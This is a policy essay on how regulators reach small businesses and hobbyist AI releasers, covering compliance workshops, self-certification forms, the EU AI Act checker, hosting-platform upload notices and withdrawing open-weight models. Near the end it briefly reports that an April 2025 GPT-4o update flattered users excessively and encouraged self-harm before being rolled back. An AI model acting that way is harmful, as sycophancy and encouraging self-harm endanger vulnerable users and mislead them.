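Fairman and Yapp (2005) studied small hairdressing salons in six English local authorities for *Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour*, a report to HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. They checked the salons against rules on hazardous substances, electrical safety and risk assessment, and interviewed the owners or managers. All the hairdressers believed they complied, but measured compliance ranged from 19.5 to 61 per cent. The hairdressers had not weighed the costs and benefits of obeying. They changed something when they noticed a gap between what they did and what they ought to do, and a face-to-face conversation was the best way to make them notice. The visitor was most likely to be an inspector, but placement officers from local colleges also changed some habits.

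In *A Review of the Literature on Preventive Occupational Health and Safety Activities*, Hasle and Limborg (2006) concluded that simple, cheap solutions passed on through personal contact seemed to work best in small firms, although few researchers had evaluated such efforts properly. A later Danish trial, *Improving safety in small enterprises*, randomly assigned 16 metalworking firms with 10 to 19 employees to receive coaching or not. Coaches and owners identified 48 safety tasks, and the owners had completed 85 per cent of them by the follow-up. The firms without a coach had no such list, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

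The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) funds free advice visits for small employers who request them. An adviser, usually from a state agency or university, walks through the workplace and lists the hazards. The adviser does not issue fines, and does not share the findings with OSHA's inspectors as long as the employer corrects the serious hazards.

Separating advice from enforcement matters because people hesitate to admit problems to an enforcer. HSE (2016) found that small firms the regulator was likely to inspect thought it existed to "govern and police" them, while firms that knew only its website saw it as a remote but benign source of information. An AI authority that both advises and fines should at least let people ask questions anonymously.

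Personal advice is hard to provide at scale. When a US rule on spray painting was about to affect 12,000 car body shops in six Midwestern states, each state's small-business advice programme had two or three staff, according to the *Region 5 Autobody ERP Briefing* (2013) from NEWMOA, an association of state environmental agencies in the north-eastern US. Even with three staff in every state, there would have been about 670 shops per adviser.

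Workshops are the usual way for a small staff to reach many firms, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested them in a randomised experiment before the same rule took effect. *Measuring the Effects of EPA Compliance Assistance in the Auto Body Sector* (Dyke-Redmond, Leggett and Crow, 2012) describes how the agency sent mailings and invitations to workshops and webinars to some body shops in eastern and central Massachusetts, and offered a control group no help until later. Visitors then checked both groups on 20 measures, such as whether a shop labelled its drums of hazardous waste. Only two measures showed a significant difference. On both, the gap was under five percentage points and more than 95 per cent of shops in each group were already complying.

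Only 15 per cent of the invited shops attended. Those that did were better than the other invited shops on five measures, and 33 points better at labelling drums. They may simply have been the more careful shops. But even if the workshops caused the whole difference in labelling, the average for the invited group would have risen by only

0.15 × 33 = 5 percentage points.

The experiment shows that an authority cannot change a trade with a workshop that six out of seven invited firms skip, though the workshops may still have helped the firms that came. EPA (2012) suggests that the result may also have been weak because paint suppliers and other vendors were already telling shops what to do.

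### Plain-language guides

A written guide costs much less than a visit. Since 1996, the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act, summarised in EPA's *SBREFA Requirements*, has required US agencies to write guides for small firms. A guide must explain in plain English what a small firm has to do to comply, and the agency must also run a programme to answer small firms' questions. In a dispute over a fine, the guide may count as evidence of whether the fine is reasonable, so a firm can benefit from having followed it even though it is not the law.

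Agencies largely ignored the duty at first. When congressional auditors asked several agencies for their guides to rules issued in 1999 and 2000, none could produce documents that met all the requirements for all its rules (GAO, *Regulatory Reform*). The law also has a large gap, because an agency need not write a guide if its head certifies that a rule will not have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities" (GAO, *Small Entity Compliance Guide Requirements*). A 2021 law added supervision by requiring an ombudsman to assess every year whether agencies are publishing their guides, according to the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2025).

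The EU could adopt the part about fines without much trouble. An authority could commit in advance that, if Annelies followed an official guide to marking AI-generated text and the guide was wrong, it would take that into account when deciding on a fine.

### How Massachusetts got small firms to check themselves

In 1997 the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) began combining a guide with workshops, a signed form and inspections for dry cleaners and photo processors. It added printers in 1998. For all three trades, it replaced most individual state permits with one set of standards and an annual declaration by each firm. MassDEP believed that small firms broke environmental rules mainly because they did not know or understand them, according to EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (2001).

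MassDEP first had to find the firms the programme would cover. With help from trade associations, it raised the number of printers it knew of from about 250 to about 1,100, photo processors from about 100 to about 500, and dry cleaners from about 30 to about 600. Before any firm received help, inspectors visited a random sample to see how well each trade was complying.

Next MassDEP ran workshops and gave the firms workbooks that industry experts had helped write. It had the dry cleaners' workbook translated into Korean because Korean families owned many of the shops. MassDEP's *Dry Cleaners Environmental Certification Workbook* (2016) includes the inspector's checklist as an appendix, so owners can check their own shops before an inspector visits.

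The owner or a senior manager then went through a form and signed it under penalty of perjury. A firm that was breaking a rule had to admit it and say how and when it would stop. By July 1999, MassDEP had sent about 160 notices to dry cleaners and photo processors that had not returned the form, and most responded. Inspectors visited some firms whose forms looked suspicious and others chosen at random.

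EPA's *Appendix* (2007) gives each trade's score, which is the average share of the relevant requirements that an inspected firm met.

| Trade | Before the first form | After the first form | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cleaners | 84% (1997) | 84% (1998) | 98% (2002) |
| Photo processors | 57% (1997) | 71% (1998) | 98% (2002) |
| Printers | 82% (1998) | 89% (1999) | 86% (2003) |

The photo processors improved impressively, but the evidence for the other two trades is weaker. Inspectors visited only a few dozen firms each time, and nobody tested whether the changes in these scores were larger than chance would produce. None of the 15 individual practices tracked among dry cleaners changed significantly in the first year. The dry cleaners' reported average gain of 5 points depended on one practice that inspectors could check at four firms before and ten after, and without that practice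 the average fell by 0.8 points.

The share of dry cleaners who regularly checked their machines for leaks rose over later rounds of the campaign, from a third in 1997 to two-thirds by 2000, according to EPA's *Environmental Results Program*. After the first round, MassDEP noticed that many cleaners were still opening machines before the cycle had finished. It told the trade association, which told its members, and by the next round more of them had installed locks to prevent this. The first round showed MassDEP which instruction had failed, which is a good reason to repeat a campaign.

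The improvement seems to have lasted. MassDEP (2012) reported that firms had maintained their performance and that 99 per cent of dry cleaners, photo processors and dentists (added later) had the right equipment. NEWMOA's *Dry Cleaner Environmental Results Program* (2014) shows that the average cleaner's use of perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent, fell from 152 gallons in 1998 to 55. But the number of cleaners in the programme also fell, from 662 to 352. If the heaviest users closed or changed solvent, the average would have fallen even without any change at the remaining cleaners.

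The forms were less reliable than the inspections. In the first year, dry cleaners and inspectors agreed on 76 per cent of answers, and in 19 per cent of cases the firm claimed to comply and the inspector disagreed. EPA's *ERP States Produce Results* (2007) reports that when Florida copied the programme for car repair shops, its inspectors found that 74 per cent of the shops they sampled were breaking at least one rule they had claimed to follow. Some of these owners may have lied, but others probably believed what they signed, as the English hairdressers did. An authority should therefore use a form to make people check their work, but should itself test a random sample to measure compliance.

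That sample can be small. To estimate compliance to within about 12 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, an authority needs roughly

n = 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.12)² = 67 inspections,

however many firms there are. It needs slightly fewer for a small population. EPA gives 50 inspections for 200 firms, 64 for 2,000 and 66 for 20,000.

### Was it the advice or the signature?

Neighbouring Rhode Island tried a voluntary version with its 367 car body shops. The state promised that shops could admit and correct faults without fear of punishment, and warned that it was more likely to inspect those that did not take part. Forty-seven per cent returned the form, and a fifth of the state's shops admitted breaking a rule. Random inspections before and after the programme, which included shops that had ignored it, found an average improvement of 21 points across the practices tracked.

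Rhode Island's result looks much better than that of EPA's workshops for the same trade in the next state, where 15 per cent attended and the invited shops did no better overall than the control group. A likely reason is that every shop was asked to answer the form, including those that thought they had nothing to learn. But Rhode Island had no control group, so some of its gain might have happened anyway. Dyke-Redmond and colleagues also followed body shops in Virginia, which received no help from EPA or the state during the study, and those shops improved by 12 to 28 points on four of 17 measures within a year.

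EPA also compared Massachusetts with Michigan, where inspectors visited every dry cleaner once a year. Dry cleaners in both states averaged 82 per cent on the six air-pollution practices that EPA could compare, although the Massachusetts figure came from only 25 firms. Michigan used 4.75 full-time staff for nearly 900 cleaners, and Massachusetts used an average of 1.83 for about 600. After adjusting for working hours and the number of cleaners using the solvent, EPA estimated that Massachusetts needed about half as many staff as Michigan. Setting up a programme like the one in Massachusetts cost states $226,000 on average.

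Michigan then tried the forms itself between 2006 and 2008. The *2004 Dry Cleaner ERP Final Report* from the state's environment department (MDEQ) records little improvement on the air rules but significant improvement on several waste and wastewater rules. Air inspectors had been visiting every year, so the cleaners had probably already learned the air rules. The forms seem to have helped most with rules that nobody had been explaining in person.

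An AI authority could copy much of this for image tools. It would send publishers a short workbook and the list of test requests its own staff use, ask them to run the tests and sign the results, and then test 67 tools at random. Making publishers sign would be harder than making dry cleaners sign, because an inspector can walk into a dry cleaner's shop, whereas Rui could ignore the form or stop using the account. Rhode Island's offer of time to correct faults without punishment would suit him better than a threat of perjury charges.

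### Official help online

The EU's online help for people bound by the AI Act opened on 8 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes a website with three main tools. The Compliance Checker is a questionnaire meant to tell users whether the Act binds them and what to do. The AI Act Explorer lets them browse the law, and a web form sends questions to the Service Desk, a team of experts who work with the AI Office. The site started in English, French and German, so Rui could not have used it in Portuguese at first. The other 21 official languages were due in early 2026. The announcement set no time limit for answering questions.

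Germany had opened its own AI Service Desk, run by the Federal Network Agency, three months earlier. According to the law firm HÄRTING, it offers a self-assessment tool called the Compliance Compass, short explanations of the rules, a way to contact the agency, and information about free training. HÄRTING considers the tool useful in clear cases but unsuitable for complex or borderline ones. The tool's answers are not binding, and the agency accepts no liability if they put a system in the wrong category.

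The Commission promised "legal certainty" when it launched the EU site, but its announcement did not say that developers could rely on the answers they got. Even if the Service Desk gave a careful answer, the courts would make the final decision. Annelies should still save a dated copy of her answers and the result. Although the copy would not prove that she had complied, it would show that she had tried, which may matter if an authority is deciding whether to fine her.

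In the UK, Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, including volunteer-run forums. Some forum owners told Ofcom they might have to close their sites. Ofcom's page for small services offers a quick checker to see whether the Act applies, a step-by-step digital toolkit for services it covers, and a mailing list for updates.

Ofcom also explains on the page how little a low-risk service has to do. After a proper risk assessment, the owner needs clear terms, a way for users to complain, the ability to review and remove illegal material quickly, and a named person responsible for compliance. Ofcom adds that it usually gives services a chance to correct problems before taking formal action. Someone thinking of closing a forum needs this information before starting on a toolkit, and AI authorities could publish something similar for hobbyists.

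### Annelies tries the Compliance Checker

A checker's result is only as reliable as its users' answers. The law firm ZwillGen tested a beta version of the Commission's tool and found that it worked well for people who already understood how the Act classified their product (*The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer*, 2025). Annelies, with her fine-tuned chat assistant, would have had trouble with nearly every question.

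A user who is unsure whether they have an AI system gets five boxes to tick, each containing part of the legal definition. Annelies does not know how much autonomy a system needs to count as autonomous, so she leaves that box empty. The tool apparently treats anything with fewer than five ticks as outside the Act, so she could close the page wrongly believing that the Act does not cover her system. The pop-up explanations would not have helped much, because most repeat the official text.

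**What is her role?** She has to say whether she is a provider, a deployer or something else. She is the provider of the assistant, though the term sounds too grand for someone who did not train the original model. She is also a deployer when she uses the assistant in her own consulting. ZwillGen's clients need more help with this question than with almost any other, and the firm recommended adding common cases such as fine-tuning someone else's model.

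The tool asks Annelies whether she has a general-purpose model or a system. She chooses "model" because she has spent weeks working on one, but she should have chosen "system". The tool then directs her to the documentation duties for companies that train general-purpose models, although her fine-tuning was far too small to make her one of them. She could have learned this from the Commission's guidelines, but the question did not direct her to them.

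**What is it for?** If she says employers will use the assistant to screen job applicants, she reaches the article on high-risk systems. This question is the easiest because she can answer it from what she knows about her business.

The tool then gives her a summary and links to the relevant articles of the Act. ZwillGen would have liked it to explain how to comply, with templates and a list of the evidence to collect. Annelies can still send the Service Desk a question, but she first has to realise that one of her answers might be wrong.

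Most of these problems arise because the questions use the law's categories. A checker for small developers could ask about things they already know and work out the categories from their answers.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did you train the model from scratch, or retrain somebody else's for weeks on a large rented cluster? | Work out how much computing you used. You may have to document the model. |
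| Can people use it through a page or app that you run? | You offer a system. If it is a chatbot, make clear that users are talking to software. |
| Does that page or app produce text, pictures, audio or video? | Mark the output so that software can recognise it. |
| Can it alter photographs of real people or make realistic pictures of them? | Add safeguards against undressing. The rule for model files on their own is unsettled, so take precautions. |
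| Will anyone use it to help decide whom to hire? | The rules for high-risk systems will probably apply from December 2027. |

Annelies would answer no to the first question and yes to the next two, and would see the right duties in about a minute. If Rui publishes only his weights, he would answer yes only to the fourth question. The page would also have to tell him that the Act may not cover unpaid work at all. These questions cannot settle difficult cases, but the checker could pass a user's answers to the Service Desk so that the user doesn't have to start again.

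### Asking a chatbot

People who fine-tune language models may well ask one about the law before they visit an official site. An AI assistant has advantages over a form. It can ask a developer what they built, use that product to explain the difference between a model and a system, and answer in the developer's own language at any hour.

It can also mislead her without her or the authority noticing. If an assistant answers without searching for recent changes, it may give her the old August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems. It may also give Rui a confident yes or no on whether unpaid publishing counts as a commercial activity, when nobody can yet know. A help desk keeps a record of the questions people ask and can correct its published answers when many people misunderstand the same point, whereas an authority never sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

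Officials can make AI assistants more likely to answer correctly by giving each duty its own web page, in ordinary text rather than a long PDF. The page should start with who is bound and show the date of the last change, and old pages should link to the current version. Officials can also test five popular assistants on 20 standard cases, including ones like Annelies's and Rui's. Marking the 100 answers would take one official perhaps two days. Repeating the test after every change in the law would show which mistakes are common enough to correct in the next notice. Until an authority has run this test, it should not send developers to a chatbot as if it were an official adviser.

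### Who asks for help

The methods differ greatly in cost. Michigan's annual visits took one member of staff for about every 190 dry cleaners, and the Massachusetts programme took one for every 330. At those rates, an authority with 10,000 publishers of image tools would need about 53 people for visits or 30 for forms and sample inspections. Video calls would save travel, and Rui could share his screen to show an adviser his model, but each call would still take an adviser's time. An online checker costs roughly the same to run for a hundred users as for a hundred thousand. Before completing its digital service, Ofcom paid £117,845 for research into small services' knowledge and habits, according to the contract notice (Ofcom, 2024), or a little over £1 for each service the Act covers.

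The cheaper methods give less thorough advice. An adviser who visits can spot a fault the owner has never thought about, but an online checker can use only what the user types. It therefore makes sense to use the checker for the many simple cases and save staff time for people whose answers are unclear or whose tools could do serious harm.

Visits on request, workshops, help desks, checkers and chatbots all depend on people suspecting that they need help. The English hairdressers all thought they were complying, so none of them had a reason to look for advice. Even regulators' best material can end up reaching only people who already pay attention. In an internal email, an Ofcom employee explained that a document answering small services' common questions had gone only to people who had signed up for Ofcom's conferences. One of them had put it on his own website, and somebody else had asked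 repeatedly whether Ofcom would publish it. Ofcom's page for small services now lists such a document, but the owners of those services still have to find the page.

Massachusetts got round this limit by finding the firms itself and requiring each one to answer. An AI authority cannot yet do that with most open-weight releasers, but it does not have to wait for them to visit its website. The five questions in the table are short enough to print on the back of a letter or show on the page where people upload models.

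## Notices through hosting platforms and developer tools

Hosting platforms can show those questions to nearly every releaser, because everyone who publishes a model there has to upload it. Rui needs an account and a page for his model, whatever name he uses and wherever he lives. When he uploads the files, he is thinking about the model and can still change it, and nobody has downloaded a copy yet.

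Some people would still miss an upload notice. Developers can upload from a script or their training software without opening the web page, so they would see the notice only if the platform sent it to that program and the program displayed it. Others published before the rule existed and may never upload again. The platform can show the notice to some of them when they edit an old model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 32.4 million recorded changes to about 3 million models on Hugging Face, or about 11 per model, although many of these probably came within days of the first upload. For everyone else, the platform has only an email address, which the owner may no longer check.

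### What a platform can do at upload

The simplest option is a message of two sentences and a link. It would take the platform a few days to write and install, but many people would click past it.

A required field makes the uploader answer a question before the model goes online, such as "Can this model make realistic pictures of real people?" Uploaders can answer wrongly, but they can't skip the question. The platform can also use the answers to show uploaders only the duties that apply to them.

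A template puts headings or draft sentences into the model card. This saves work for releasers who want to document a model and don't know how, but it does little to get unwilling releasers to document theirs. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 32,111 model cards, which found that sections such as limitations and environmental impact were rarely filled in.

The platform can also check the upload automatically and notify the owner of anything missing, or refuse to publish the model until the owner fixes the problem.

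The table shows roughly how much work it would take a platform to do each of these for a million uploads, about as many models as Hugging Face adds in a year. The times are guesses, and so is the assumption that an automatic check would wrongly flag one model in a hundred.

| Step | Cost for a million uploads | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Message, 10 seconds to read | 2,800 hours of releasers' time | Informs those who read it |
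| Required field, 1 minute to answer | 17,000 hours of releasers' time | Everyone answers, some wrongly |
| Template, 30 minutes to complete | 500,000 hours of releasers' time | Better cards from willing releasers, pasted text from others |
| Automatic check, 15 minutes to review each error | 2,500 hours of staff time, plus computing | Finds faults the owner had not noticed |
| Refusal, with the same error rate | The same staff time, and 10,000 lawful models held up | Keeps faulty models off this platform, and gives their makers a reason to leave |

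Most of the burden falls on people who are not paid for their time. A platform can reduce it by first sorting uploads by task.

### How California used the app stores

Regulators have tried reaching mobile app developers through app stores. California requires commercial online services that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy. In 2011 its attorney general, Kamala Harris, thought the law covered apps, but few developers had noticed. According to ZwillGen's *Leading Mobile App Platforms Sign Privacy Agreement with California AG* (2012), 22 of the 30 most downloaded apps had no policy, and more than 50,000 developers had apps in the major stores. Inside Privacy's *Mobile App Platforms Agree to Require Mobile Apps to Display Privacy Policies* reports that Harris called the store owners together because their platforms made up most of the market.

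Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones, signed the California Attorney General's *Joint Statement of Principles* in February 2012. They agreed to include a field for a privacy policy, or a link to one, in the form for submitting a new or updated app, and to show what the developer entered to users in the store. They also agreed to let users report apps that broke the law and to have a process for responding. But developers could leave the field empty, and the statement did not legally bind the companies.

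The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, checked popular apps in September 2011 and again in June 2012, four months after the agreement. Its *FPF Mobile Apps Study* (2012) gives both sets of results.

| Popular apps | With a privacy policy, September 2011 | With a privacy policy, June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, free | 40% | 84% |
| Apple, paid | 60% | 64% |
| Google, free | 70% | 76% |
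| Google, paid | 30% | 48% |

The seemingly large increase for Apple's free apps was from 4 apps out of 10 to 21 out of 25. Each percentage for 2011 is based on only ten apps, so the smaller increases may be due to chance. Some of the improvement also began before the agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mobile Apps Survey* (2011) found that the share of paid apps with a policy had risen from 26 to 33 per cent since that May.

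The new field cannot explain all of the increase either. In June 2012 only 20 per cent of Google's free apps had a policy on their store page, although 76 per cent had one somewhere. The stores were still putting the agreement into practice, and developers may have acted because of the publicity, or because an advertising company required a policy. The field would have solved the whole problem for at least one app, Star Chart. Its makers told the Future of Privacy Forum that they had a policy, but they had not linked to it from the app or either store.

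In October 2012 Harris began writing to developers directly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Notifies Mobile App Developers of Non-Compliance* (2012) announced letters about up to 100 apps, starting with the most popular. Developers had 30 days to post a policy and risked a fine of up to $2,500 for each download of an app without one. The state had used the stores to reach all developers, which let it limit its own letters to a number a small office could handle.

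The US Federal Trade Commission took a gentler approach in 2013. Before new rules on children's privacy took effect on 1 July, it sent educational letters to more than 90 businesses in the United States and abroad whose services seemed to collect children's data. One version was for businesses that might be collecting pictures or sound, and another was for those that might be tracking children with identifiers such as cookies. The letters were not official findings, and the agency ran an email hotline for questions.

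In a survey published in December 2012, 20 per cent of children's apps gave parents a link to a privacy policy before download. A later FTC survey of 364 children's apps found that more than 45 per cent had a link on their store page. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists several possible reasons for the increase, including the new federal rules, the fields in the stores, the California agreement, and Apple's decision to require a link from every app in its children's section. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much the letters or the fields contributed.

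Five years after the agreement, most apps in Google's store still had no link to a privacy policy. Story, Zimmeck and Sadeh (2018), in *Which Apps have Privacy Policies?*, collected the store pages of more than a million apps three times. The share with a link rose from 41.7 per cent in September 2017 to 51.8 per cent in May 2018. Not every app needs a policy, because some collect no personal data. But even among apps listed as sharing their users' location, only 63.1 per cent had a link.

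The rise of ten points is less encouraging than it sounds. Multiplying the shares by the number of apps in each collection gives:

with a link: 594,000 in 2017, 541,000 in 2018

without a link: 830,000 in 2017, 504,000 in 2018

So there were fewer apps with links at the end than at the start, and the share rose because apps without links disappeared faster. Google had announced that it would remove or hide apps that collected sensitive information without a policy, which may explain much of this. It had also changed how it recommended related apps, which made apps harder for the researchers to find. The figures therefore can't show how many developers wrote a policy because somebody told them to.

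Every app in the store's family categories linked to a policy, because Google required a link for admission. Developers without a policy could still publish elsewhere in the store. Refusing apps that don't meet a requirement can ensure that every admitted app does, but the refused developers may not change their products.

A link is also weak evidence of what the app does. Story and colleagues found the same policy text in apps from apparently unrelated organisations, and suspected that some developers had used a generator and others had copied the text. If a hosting platform asks for a link to a training-data summary, some releasers will probably copy the summary of the model they started from.

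### What releasers write without being asked

Hugging Face won't run a Space (a small web application) without a card that holds its settings, but cards are optional for models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 99.5 per cent of Spaces have a card, compared with 66.4 per cent of models. However, they checked only whether a card existed, so one containing nothing but settings counted.

The platform has no compulsory field for the AI Act, and without one, only a tiny share of cards mention it. The researchers, at the University of Passau in Germany, searched the cards of models, datasets and Spaces, along with a million discussion threads and the notes on 73 million changes. Two people read and categorized every match, and discarded more than half. Many of the false matches were for "AIA", an abbreviation of the Act that is also the code for the language Arosi. An authority that searches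 a platform for mentions of its own rule will also need to check the results by hand.

| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Notes on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States compliance or who is responsible | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Explains the Act or uses it as data | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offers a tool for complying | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Says the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleges a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
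| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

In the first row, some owners state that their model complies. Others pass the responsibility to whoever uses it, or to the developer of the original model. A few warn that the system may count as high-risk. Hardly any owners explain what they did, so readers can't tell a careful releaser from one who pasted in a sentence. A template with a field for "AI Act status" would probably produce thousands more of these statements. It would be better to ask for details readers can check, such as a link to the training-data summary or the name of the marking tool.

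Platforms could also spread mistakes about the Act. In one of the nine claims that the Act does not apply, the owner explained that the release was uncertified because no authority yet existed to certify it. Another owner mistook the Commission's figure of 10²³ operations for a threshold in the Act itself. If a platform put the same mistake into its upload form, it would mislead every releaser who trusted the form.

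Users have tried to police each other, with little success. One user opened ten of the 15 discussions that alleged a violation, typically warning the owner of severe liability. Commenters reported this user as spam in three of the ten, and owners hid two. Most of the other five were complaints about missing licences or copyright. Volunteers who want to warn releasers about a law will therefore have trouble distinguishing themselves from nuisances, which gives notices from the platform itself an advantage.

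Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that whether releasers mention the Act does not prove whether they comply with it. The search also excluded private and restricted models. Still, the researchers find the contrast with the GDPR striking, because statements of compliance with that law are common. They can't tell whether releasers are unaware that they should document compliance, have other priorities, or lack a template.

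### Checks modelled on GitHub's security alerts

They propose an automatic check like the one on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. GitHub compares the packages in a project with a list of known security faults and warns the owner if it finds a match. A platform for AI models could similarly work out whether a model needs documentation under the Act, check whether that documentation is there, and tell the owner what to add.

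GitHub's alerts are an appealing example for safety notices because each is about a particular fault in a particular project, appears where the owner already works, and doesn't require anyone to look up an address. But the study gives no figures on how many owners act on the alerts, and many AI models, like the neglected websites in earlier email campaigns, have no active owner to read one.

The legal question is also harder to automate than the security one. A package version is either on GitHub's list or not, but most of what decides whether a model needs documentation, such as the computing that went into it, is not in the files. A program that asked every model for an AI Act statement would wrongly warn most of its audience. It could do better with narrow checks:

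- Does the card declare a licence in a form that software can read?
- If the owner says the model is general-purpose, is there a link to a training-data summary?
- If a demonstration page makes pictures, do the pictures carry a mark?

The last check would be the most useful because the platform could run the page, test a picture and send the owner the result. It would identify people who, like Rui, label the card but not the pictures.

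The researchers also suggest that a language model could help owners add the missing text to their cards, which would save a lot of time if, as they note, the model really complies. But a fluent, unchecked paragraph about training data would be worse than an empty heading, so the software should leave blank whatever it can't find in the owner's records. If platforms won't build such tools, the researchers suggest that the community run them at scale. Volunteers who do so should ask the platform to deliver the results, because owners reacted badly to the last person who tried.

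### California's duty on hosts

Nothing so far requires platforms to do any of this. Gorwa and Veale (2024) concluded in *Moderating model marketplaces* that sites such as Hugging Face fell between the main laws on online platforms and those on AI, and were regulating themselves without clear guidance.

From 1 January 2027, under California's AB 853, a host "shall not knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place certain disclosures in its output (California Legislature, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*). The bill became law in October 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a host is any website or application that lets a California resident download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, whether or not anyone pays. Hugging Face clearly meets this definition, and a much smaller site in another country would too.

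The disclosures apply to images, video and audio but not to text, as the National Law Review explains. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* describes one of them, a hidden mark, as permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. This may not be very feasible with a downloadable model, because users can often delete the marking step, just as they can delete a filter.

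It is unclear how many small releasers the rule will affect. According to the California Legislature's summary, the underlying Act requires makers of systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users to add disclosures. The host's duty does not repeat that threshold. A host could read it as covering only systems whose makers already have the duty, which would exclude Rui's model. Or it could read it as covering every image generator on the site, in which case the platform might have to take down Rui's model even though Rui has no duty under the law. In response to the rule, a cautious host will probably ask everyone who uploads an image, video or audio generator whether their model adds the marks.

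Much also depends on the word "knowingly". If a regulator writes to a host and names an unmarked model, the host can no longer say that it did not know. One letter listing 500 models could therefore replace 500 separate letters, since the host would have to contact the owners or remove the models. But the word also gives hosts a reason not to run automatic checks, because they would have to act on any faults they found. A legislature that wants such checks should protect platforms that find a fault and give the owner a short time to repair it.

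AB 853's section on hosts contains only the prohibition and its starting date, and does not require a host to warn the releaser, give a reason or consider an appeal. Consumer Reports was among the bill's supporters, and industry groups including the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*.

### Removing too much, and driving people away

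A host that faces such a duty has good reason to remove more models than it must. A hobbyist's model earns the host almost nothing, while Mayer Brown puts the penalty for a violation at $5,000. If the host is unsure whether a model adds the right marks, it risks less money by deleting the model. Deletion hurts the releaser and anyone whose software depends on the model.

Platforms also make rules in response to individual cases. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and popular YouTuber, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first said that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched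 off the demonstration and the one-click installation. The staff then decided to block it completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Kilcher could not have looked up the rule beforehand, and the conditions changed after the company announced them. A private company may choose what to host, and many people would agree with this decision, but such treatment would be unacceptable if the platform were applying a public law. An authority that asks platforms for help should write the questions and the explanation itself, publish both, and correct them when the law changes. A platform that removes a model should tell the owner which rule it applied and what would get the model restored, and should have a person review any objection. It should also allow some time for repairs before removing a model, except for tools that make child abuse material or digitally undress people, where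 every day of delay does harm.

Releasers who object can move to another host or a private chat group. AB 853 would cover the other host too, but a small site may have no one to handle legal notices from California, and a chat group has no upload form on which to show a notice. Few releasers would leave over a message or a short question, but a refusal gives them a reason to. Those who leave will also miss later notices that they might have followed. Refusals therefore make sense for the few tools that can do serious harm in anyone's hands, but they are a poor way to get releasers to submit paperwork.

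Sending notices through platforms mostly means relying on Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy for $12.9 billion in September 2026. The year before, Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). US Justice Department officials have since asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

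Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' models, clouds and chips. That pledge concerns competition. An upload notice could still survive the sale, and a large owner may have more staff to build one. But a notice that depends only on a friendly arrangement with the current managers could disappear when they leave, and a company that sells chips to model developers may not want to slow their uploads. An authority negotiating a notice now should put the terms in writing and ask for warning before the platform changes or removes it.

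An AI authority should also design the notice to work on more than one site. California signed up six companies at once, and Facebook joined a few months later. The authority could publish its message and questions as a small file that any host can load, with translations and the date of the last change. The makers of fine-tuning software could use the same file to show the questions when the program saves a finished model. Rui would then see them before deciding where to publish, even if he meant to share the model only on his chat server.

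## Reaching people who hold copies

An upload notice comes too late for models that are already in circulation. Suppose a law clearly covers Rui, and an authority tells him that his most popular image model breaks it. He deletes the model the same evening. By then 4,000 people have downloaded it. One has converted it to run on laptops, another has fine-tuned it, and a small company in Lyon has built a photo editor on the fine-tuned version, but the authority wrote only to Rui.

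### Recalling a kettle and withdrawing a model

A company that finds its kettles overheating can ask shops to stop selling them, write to customers who registered their guarantee, and put up posters with the serial numbers. Some owners never respond, but each kettle returned leaves one fewer in use, because nobody has made copies of it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version without users having to read a notice or return anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights and people were downloading them from Hugging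 Face more than 3 million times a month.

Someone who publishes weights can stop offering them, but usually has no list of who downloaded them. Download counts don't identify users, and people can download most models on Hugging Face without an account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one.

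### Who can still get the message

When Rui deletes the model's page, he also loses the best place for a warning. People who come back for an update will see an error and may assume that he closed his account. He should delete the files but keep the page, with a short note on the fault, which versions have it and what to do about it. A platform that removes a model itself should leave the same explanation. Removing the files is still worthwhile because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it makes copies harder to find and is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, even though nobody can withdraw all the copies.

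Neither Rui nor the platform can see the copies on other people's machines. But programs that load a model by name often check the platform for a newer version when they start. The platform could respond with a short warning if the makers of those programs agreed to display it. People who run the model offline would have to hear about the problem from a forum, a chat server or the news.

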